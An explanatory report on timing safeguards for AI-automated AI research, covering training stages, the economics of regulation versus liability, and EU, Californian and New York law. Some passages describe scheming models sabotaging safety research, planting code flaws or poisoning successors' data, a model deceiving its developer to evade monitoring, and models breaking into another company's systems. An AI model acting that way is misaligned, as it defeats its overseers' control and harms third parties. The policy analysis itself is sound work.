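# When Safeguards on Automated AI Research Should Take Effect

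## Automated AI research and the stages at which a safeguard can apply

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that makes later AI systems more capable. Leading AI companies give this work to their newest models, often months before the public can use them. During that period, a model can harm the company and people outside it. Companies, governments and outside researchers have therefore proposed safeguards such as testing, monitoring, limits on use, outside review, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Much of the disagreement is about timing. A safeguard can take effect before a model exists, while the model is being trained, when staff begin to use it, once its effects show, or only after someone has been harmed.

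### From assistance to full automation

Building a leading AI model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small-scale version of this whole process. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and is told to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The same skill applied to full-size training code speeds up development of the next model, and companies do use their models in that work. OpenAI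 has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

In the speed test, people set the goal and the scoring method. A more open-ended project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, left more to the AI. Agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric,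 and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Both cases fall short of full automation. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, offers a scale for measuring how far. It splits the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI assists while a human drives and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. A company whose AI worked at level 5 on every task needed to build a model would have recursive self-improvement, the field's term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor.

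Anthropic now publishes its own position on this scale, using the method set out in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters article from September 2026, reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic scores itself on a rubric that Epoch AI calls quite subjective, so the steep rise since March is probably more informative than the exact level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. It reports that the company's systems have reached the level of a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few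 days, while people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### One model from plan to harm

Before a company trains a new model for research, all its options are still open, including not training the model at all. It has no model to examine yet, but it can forecast what the model will be able to do from how much computing power it can use and how the previous generation turned out. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, urges companies to make such forecasts and to avoid building models that their protections cannot handle.

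In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Engineers track its progress by the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 (in natural logarithms) corresponds to a perplexity of *e*², or about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The loss does not depend on later training, so it doesn't show how the finished model will perform or behave. During pretraining, engineers can still stop the run or change the data.

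During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one point in the run. A checkpoint is the first version of the model that anyone can test or steal. Tests on an early checkpoint tend to understate the final model's abilities, because later training draws out abilities that the raw model shows only inconsistently. If the run has gone wrong, the company can go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose only the training done since then.

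Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Testers can now study how the model behaves as well as what it knows, and further training can still change both. But the model is also taking actions by this stage, and METR warns that an AI could already pursue unintended goals.

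The next stage is internal deployment, which means making a model available for use only inside the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. Charnock and colleagues instead define an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, because a model sold to the public may do the same sensitive work in-house. Their definition covers more models, but the narrower one identifies the period when outsiders have no access, which is the period that matters most for timing safeguards. Statutes have their own definitions.

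At first a small group tries the model. The company has test results but no record of how the model behaves on real work, where it may hold permissions that no customer would get. Withdrawing the model or narrowing those permissions causes little disruption at this stage. Once the model is in wide internal use, the company can learn far more about its behavior from logs than from any test. KSL reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. The company screened each action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion, or over 21,000 in a month. But switching the model off at this stage leaves its past work in place. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging in May 2026, and a successor may already have trained on data that its predecessor produced.

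Public release brings in outside users and testers, who find uses and faults that staff missed. The company can still take the model off its servers, but if it has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Some effects, such as a faster pace of research or a pattern of misbehaviour across many tasks, become visible only later or in aggregate. If harm follows, investigators can establish what the model did, but the only decisions left are about repair, compensation and the next model.

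Real development is less orderly. Epoch AI considered arranging its list of research tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because the process can be so complex. The chances of correction also do not shrink evenly as knowledge grows. METR observes that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, whereas training leaves behind weights that a thief may take even if nobody ever runs the model again. The company could delete the weights, but it would lose what it had paid to create, and any copy already stolen would remain.

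### What brings a safeguard into force, and when work on it must start

A trigger is the event or finding that brings a safeguard into force. It may be a forecast, a test result or an observed effect.

A safeguard triggered by a forecast can take effect before the dangerous ability exists. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a trigger that relies partly on forecasts. According to Kaplan, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A wrong forecast may hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

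Test results are based on an actual model. METR asks that companies, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. But a test can only cover what its designers thought to measure. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which a benchmark can capture, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Observed effects arrive last, but they avoid this gap because they come from real work. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as a year earlier.

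Work on a safeguard has to start before the date on which it takes effect. Suppose that a system for monitoring research agents takes four months to build, and that a company will need it one month after a model passes some test. Work must then begin three months before the model passes, when the company can only forecast the result. In general, if a safeguard takes *b* months to build and the trigger gives *t* months' notice, work has to start *b* − *t* months before the trigger. The designers also have to plan for agents that improve during construction. Anthropic put the doubling time for the length of task that models can reliably complete at roughly four months, so by the time the monitor was finished, agents would be doing tasks about twice as long as when work on it began.

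In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals and conduct match what its developers intend. The company had raised the standard it required before training and did not yet meet it; no incident prompted the delay. Even a finished safeguard may need more work. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities.

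### Four dangers that start before release

Anyone who stole a model's weights would gain its abilities without the developer's restraints. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are a prime target because they may be well ahead of any public model in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They think the industry's current security is likely insufficient against attackers as capable as nation-states.

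A company's employees or leaders could misuse a powerful model for their own ends without having to break into its systems, and few people outside the company would know that the model existed.

A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could also influence its successors. Stix and colleagues worry about a company unknowingly giving its research to a "scheming" model, one that pursues such goals covertly and strategically. The model might skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the data used to train the next model, and the resulting flaws could remain after it is replaced.

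Progress may also outpace oversight. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it, which would force a company to choose between slowing down and approving work that nobody has checked. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up. OpenAI sees a benefit in the same automation because an automated researcher could also work on safety. Whether that helps in time depends on how much of the work is devoted to safety.

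A rule that applies only at public release comes too late for risks that arise while a model is still in-house. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release suits cars, toys and medical devices because their main risk falls on the consumer. Possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who are not its customers. METR compared this to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before deployment. By the time a model is released, thieves have had months to copy its weights and staff have had months to misuse it. The model may also have helped build its successor and sped up research that reviewers were struggling to follow. A company might also keep its best model in-house permanently, which Stix and colleagues expect to happen more often, and a release rule would never apply to that model. METR still considered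 testing before release likely necessary to guard against outside misuse such as cybercrime, but it objected that companies and evaluators had built their safety policies around release.

There are four competing positions on when the main safeguards should apply. The first is to require them before or during training, on the reasoning that a dangerous model poses a risk as soon as its weights exist. The second is to allow training but require a check before the company uses the model internally. The third is to wait for evidence from actual use and tighten controls if AI research accelerates or the model misbehaves. The fourth is to leave precautions to the developer and make it pay for any resulting harm.

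## The economic theory of preventing harm by rule or deterring it by liability

Economists have long studied when protections against accidents should take effect, mostly for drivers, factories and polluters. They compare ex ante regulation with ex post liability. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before it starts an activity, whether or not harm follows, while ex post liability makes the company pay for harm after it happens. Liability can still change behaviour before an accident, because a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

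Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) treats the choice between regulating beforehand and imposing liability afterwards as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Police who enforce a speed limit are monitoring an input, since they fine speeding drivers even if they hit nobody. A court that makes a driver pay for a crash is monitoring an output. Monitoring inputs makes sense when they are easy to observe and closely tied to the harm. If the danger also depends on tiredness, worn tyres and attention, it may be cheaper to wait for crashes and make drivers pay for them. In automated AI research, the inputs include security for the model weights and monitoring of agents, and an output might be a cyberattack that uses a stolen model. A safeguard triggered by faster research or by misbehaviour falls somewhere between the two, since it responds to an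 outcome that may not yet have hurt anyone.

### How liability would work in an ideal world

Suppose a company spends *x* on care. Spending more lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident, which would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

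In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (2008) describes two forms of liability that would each lead a company to take this level of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, so its own costs equal the sum that society wants to minimise. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at the ideal level, meeting it is cheaper than falling short. A court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, while a court judging negligence must also determine the ideal level of care and how much care the company took. Negligence is nevertheless the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

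Galle (2015) notes in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* that if everyone had perfect information, behaved rationally and could borrow or insure without limit, it would not matter whether a company faced the cost before or after the harm. Timing matters because these conditions do not hold.

### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that decide whether regulation or liability works better. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), adds the mathematics and many everyday examples. Both appeared in journals in 1984.

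Much depends on who knows more about the risk. Someone cutting down a tree in the back garden can see which way it leans and how close the neighbour's garage is, but an agency writing rules for tree-felling can't. Liability leaves the decision to the person creating the risk, so this factor favours liability whenever people understand their own risks better than officials do. It sometimes favours a rule instead. An agency can easily find out how to pasteurise milk safely, and a company may lack the medical or ecological expertise needed to judge some health and environmental risks.

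Another factor is whether the injurer can pay. A hotel owner with $2 million in assets can lose no more than $2 million, whether a fire does $2 million of damage or $50 million. The prospect of an award above $2 million therefore gives the owner no further reason to install sprinklers. Economists call an owner who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. Inability to pay favours a rule, because an inspector can require sprinklers whatever the owner's wealth.

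The injurer may also escape suit. A worker with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or something natural. In other cases the harm appears only after many years, or affects so many people so slightly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. A company that expects to pay for only some of the harm it does will take too little care, so the chance of escaping suit also favours a rule. Courts could in principle restore the full incentive by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability of liability. A company with a one-in-four chance of being liable would then owe four times the harm. But larger awards are more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

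Liability usually costs less to run than rules. A permit system for tree-felling would need officials to handle every application, whereas a court gets involved only when a tree causes damage. If the threat of a lawsuit made people careful enough to prevent all harm, liability would cost nothing to run. But individual cases are expensive. In the 2008 survey, Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs at least equal the amount victims receive. This matters most when there are many victims. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), consider well-designed rules for air pollution cheaper than having each victim take polluters to court.

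### Why a rule and liability can work better together

Shavell's model includes the weaknesses of both regulation and liability. The regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Each company knows its own risk, but it may not be sued or may be unable to pay damages.

An example shows how the two can correct each other. An accident would do $49 million of harm at a low-risk company and $289 million at a high-risk one. Either company can reduce its probability of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*) by spending *x* million dollars on care. If an accident would do *h* million dollars of harm, the cost of care plus the expected harm is *x* + *h*/(1 + *x*), which is lowest when 1 + *x* = √*h*. The low-risk company should therefore spend $6 million and the high-risk company $16 million. A regulator that knows only the average harm, $169 million,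 would do best to require $12 million from both. That is twice what the low-risk company should spend and three-quarters of what the high-risk company should.

Adding liability lets the regulator lower its standard to $6 million. Both companies can pay in full, but there is only a 64% chance that the victims will sue, so each company acts as if the harm were 64% of its real size. Liability alone would lead the low-risk company to spend $4.6 million and the high-risk company $12.6 million. With both liability and the lower standard, the low-risk company spends $6 million, which is the right amount. The high-risk company still spends $12.6 million for fear of a lawsuit, which is too little but more than the old rule required.

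| Arrangement | Low-risk company spends ($m) | High-risk company spends ($m) | Total cost of care and expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 6 | 16 | 46.0 |
| Rule alone | 12 | 12 | 50.0 |
| Liability alone, 64% chance of suit | 4.6 | 12.6 | 47.2 |
| Rule of $6m plus liability, 64% chance of suit | 6 | 12.6 | 46.9 |
| Liability alone, 25% chance of suit | 2.5 | 7.5 | 58.0 |
| Rule of $12m plus liability, 25% chance of suit | 12 | 12 | 50.0 |

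Most of the gain over the rule alone comes from no longer overburdening the low-risk company. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to 25%, liability is too weak to make either company spend more than $12 million. Liability then adds nothing, and the regulator should return to its original standard.

Shavell's example shows the same pattern for a large group of people who might each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best rule requires each person to take $86.12 of care. If everyone has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, the best rule to combine with liability requires $70, and it affects only those who would do less than about $13,000 of harm. If everyone has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of facing suit, the best rule again requires $86.12, and nobody takes more care than it requires.

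For this combination to work, a company that obeys the rule must still be liable for harm. Otherwise the high-risk company would stop at $6 million. Courts generally follow this principle, but *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that in some situations, compliance with a safety standard should protect a company from liability altogether. When courts make mistakes, lawsuits become unpredictable and may discourage companies from useful activities. But without liability, companies would have no legal incentive to do more than the standard requires, so a regulator offering this protection in the example would have to go back to requiring $12 million from both companies.

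Kolstad and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 1990) give a different reason for using both rules and liability. In their model, companies can pay damages and are always sued, but they don't know how much care a court will demand. An extra dollar spent on care reduces the expected harm and also makes a finding of negligence less likely. If a company can predict the court's standard fairly well, a little more care greatly improves its legal position, so it tends to spend too much. If the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes its chances in court, and it may well escape liability anyway, so it spends too little. They gave genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this kind of uncertainty.

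When a company is uncertain what standard of care a court will apply, a minimum rule helps because the company knows that no court will accept less. It raises its estimate of the court's standard and takes more care than the rule requires. The best rule is therefore again lower than the ideal level of care. But if the company was already taking too much care, any such rule makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) regarded the argument as a conjecture that still needed completing, in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*.

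### A company that uses AI for its own research

An AI company knows far more about its research agents than any regulator does, because it has their logs, their test results and the plans for the next training run. When Anthropic's screening blocks an agent's action, staff can investigate whether the action was dangerous or a harmless mistake, and adjust the controls. An agency would struggle to write rules as detailed as those controls, or to keep them up to date as the agents improve. A crude rule could divert researchers from the protections that matter most in their own company. On Shavell's reasoning, this is a strong argument for leaving decisions to the company and holding it liable for its mistakes.

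But a company can know its AI model well and still misjudge the risk. Shavell extended the economic model to cases in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not, so a rule can make up for their underestimate. For instance, an intelligence agency may know more than an AI company about foreign plans to steal model weights. If the agency can share what it knows, the company can act on it and the case for a rule is weaker. Shavell's argument applies when the information is too complex or technical to pass on.

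A regulator can also learn about the companies it oversees. In mathematical simulations, Galle found that gathering even modest information in advance sharply reduces the cost of dealing with companies that differ from one another. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so officials could study each one and adapt its requirements, which they could not do for every tree owner. The fact that companies know more than the regulator is therefore a stronger objection to a detailed uniform rule than to a basic minimum or to outside review.

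Ability to pay, however, favors rules. Attackers with a stolen model could do more damage than even a very large developer could pay for, and money cannot fully compensate for a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may also include safety rules.

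Victims might also have trouble bringing a case. The target of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attackers used or where they got it. If a misaligned model planted a flaw in its successor, the harm could come years later, after the company had retired the first model. The victim would have to show that the earlier model caused the harm, probably from records that only the company holds. A 64% chance of suit seems too high for harms like these.

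It is less clear whether running costs favor rules or liability. Liability costs little as long as serious accidents are rare. But supervising a few companies is much cheaper than supervising millions of drivers, and a trial over whether an AI agent had sabotaged a training run would need a great deal of expert evidence. Running costs probably matter less than the other factors, because either system would cost little compared with the harm from a major accident.

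Negligence law is also weak for research because courts judge how carefully a company carried out an activity, but seldom whether it should have done so much of it. Suppose the high-risk company in the example faces the same risk each time it runs a research project and always takes the ideal care. Each project costs society $33 million: $16 million in care and $17 million in expected harm. Because the company is not negligent, it pays only the $16 million, so it would go ahead with a project worth $20 million to it, although society would lose $13 million. Shavell names research and development as an activity that courts would find hard to bring into the negligence standard. An AI company could monitor every agent with reasonable care and still run too many of them, or build new models faster than its reviewers can understand them. Strict liability would make it pay for the expected harm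 of each extra project, as long as it could afford to. A rule could limit the amount or pace of research directly.

### Where the theory's assumptions are weak

In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average harm companies might do, and each company knows its own figure. Nobody has such figures for automated AI research. It has no long accident record, as cars do, and estimates of the worst case range from a costly security breach to the loss of human control over AI. This weakens both rules and liability, because a regulator cannot calculate the right standard and a company cannot calculate what it may owe. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that rules alone might suit a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic, because a lawsuit would have little chance of success.

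The theory also assumes that companies weigh all their costs rationally. A company racing its rivals may care more about the next few months than about a lawsuit in five years. Its managers may gain a lot from finishing first and lose little personally if the company later goes bankrupt. Insurance could make the company pay some of the future cost now. According to *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a response to Galle, liability insurance turns liability into a form of advance regulation. For example, an insurer can charge careless companies more, but only if it can observe how much care they take. Shavell warns that when it can't, full coverage weakens the incentive to be careful. An insurer of AI research would need access to systems that companies now show to very few outsiders.

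Liability requires courts to establish what happened and what a careful company would have done. In a field with so few established practices, judges would have little to compare a company with. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty leads to too little care. After a large enough disaster, the courts might not be working at all.

Rules need a competent regulator. Shavell assumes that the regulator picks the standard that minimises total cost, although he accepts that interest groups influence real decisions. An AI regulator would rely on the companies for much of its information and compete with them for technical staff. It might require something easy to check, such as a fixed set of tests, and miss the danger those tests were supposed to find. Kolstad and colleagues assume that companies know exactly what the rule requires and that the regulator enforces it with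 certainty. Neither would be true of a vague duty to keep internal models safe.

In these models, a company also chooses its level of care only once, but an AI company makes a series of decisions, from planning a model to using it, and learns more at each stage. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a version of this problem in which a regulator learns more about an activity only after it has begun, when undoing it is costly.

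## What laws and company policies now require at each stage

None of the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get permission before it trains a powerful model or uses it for AI research. The laws mostly require companies to assess their own risks, disclose the results and report serious incidents. A few rules could stop a company from using a model in-house, but most of them let the company judge whether the risk is acceptable.

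### The EU's trigger: computing power used in training

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models (the kind that power chatbots and coding agents) to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, estimates that this threshold applies to roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

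A developer can estimate the total before training starts, using the common approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights in the model and *D* the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or the developer learning that it will. The plan for a training run fixes both *N* and *D*, so the two weeks can begin before training does. But the developer can start training without waiting for a reply. The threshold is also based only on the size of the run, so it applies equally to a model that is good at AI research and one that is good at translation.

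The EU AI Act requires a company whose model has systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it appeared in 2025, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Under the resulting rule, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), they may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

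The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to evaluate their covered models for it. They must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how each model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But the Code does not set a level of automation, or a speed of research, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, so each company chooses its own.

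The AI Office could not punish violations of these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly, order corrections, restrict or withdraw models from the EU market and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley, a law firm, lists its main changes as later deadlines for "high-risk" systems, new prohibited practices and simplifications. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These would usually include a company's research agents, if the Act covers them.

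### Does the Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

Legislators based the AI Act on product-safety law, so its duties depend on when a product reaches the market or its first user. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the interface, tools and permissions it needs to act. A system falls under the Act when its provider "places it on the market" or "puts it into service", and putting into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. A model alone falls under the Act only when its provider places it on the market.

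On a plain reading, a model that nobody outside the company can buy or use is not on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The law firm Weil therefore says the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, unless a product or service depends on that model or its use affects people's rights.

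Pistillo finds a different argument for applying the Act more persuasive. A model needs access to code, computing power and permission to launch experiments before it can do much research, and a company that supplies these has built a system. When staff in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for both the system and the model would then apply. Otherwise, the Act might cover an in-house research agent but not the model inside it, which would make the rules hard to enforce.

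The two sides may be closer than they seem. Freshfields, another law firm, lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which include using it for certain internal processes. If Weil's conditions are the right test, whether internal use for AI research counts depends largely on whether that research is essential to the company's products. Anthropic would have trouble calling Claude inessential when it writes most of the company's new code. A company could reply that its current products would work just as well without the agents building the next ones.

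Even if the Act covers internal use in general, it exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes into service. Pistillo concludes that both exemptions are consistent with covering internal use, because the Act would still apply once staff begin to use a system, unless the system's only purpose is science. A general model that also drafts contracts and answers staff questions would not qualify for the scientific exemption. A model trained and used only for AI research, the kind most likely to speed up AI development, would have a better claim to it.

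Whether the Act applies also depends on where a company uses the agent and its results. An agent that engineers use in a Paris office is in use in the EU. If engineers use the agent only in California, the Act might still apply when the company sends the agent's research results to staff in the EU, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output is used there. The Act probably would not apply to a company that kept both the agent and its results in the United States.

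This question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. In September, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. The answer matters most for a model that stays in-house permanently, because if a developer later sells a model in Europe, the Code's duties for that model go back to its development.

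### California and New York: reports on internal use

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and directly addresses internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before its release. Faster AI research would count only if the company could foresee it contributing to harm on that scale.

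A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. The company must also describe how it reviews its assessments and protections before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the law does not define "extensively". A company could give a new model to a few hundred researchers and still argue that its use was not yet extensive.

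Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. These summaries are confidential, and the state does not automatically receive the test results behind them. However, they are covered by a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) highlights.

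California's law gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Signatories to the EU Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves stolen weights, even if nobody has been hurt. California's law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind of incident is especially relevant to research agents.

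New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, does not apply until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to SB 53. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the penalties. Large developers will send their quarterly summaries on internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, which Davis Polk highlights as a difference from California. The department can also write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),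 so it may be able to settle questions the law leaves open.

The largest penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, or 3% of revenue, while California's would be 0.01% per violation. A company several weeks ahead of its rivals would be unlikely to give up that lead to avoid a $1 million penalty. Fear of bad publicity, or of giving victims evidence for a lawsuit, is probably a stronger reason to comply.

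California lets companies design their own protections, and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy without delaying all action in the meantime. The report also lists the full automation of AI research among the problems California still has to address.

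### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should also assess them, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

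The agreement is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the agreement mentions the possibility of future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". On timing, the agreement matters mainly because it mentions training, whereas most duties in the state laws apply to the company as a whole or begin when a model is in use.

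### Anthropic: "observe or expect"

Unlike the laws, the companies' own policies define how much automation of AI research is too much. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets a threshold that can be reached in two ways.

One way for Anthropic to cross the threshold is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify.

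The other route, acceleration, requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

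Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase in effective scale. Two such years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so the company would have to achieve 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold. This standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms made two years' progress in one while computing power grew as usual, the increase would be 9 × 3 = 27-fold. Since 27 is 3³ and 9 is 3², that is only one and a half times the normal rate. Algorithms would have to improve at three times their normal rate to reach 81-fold.

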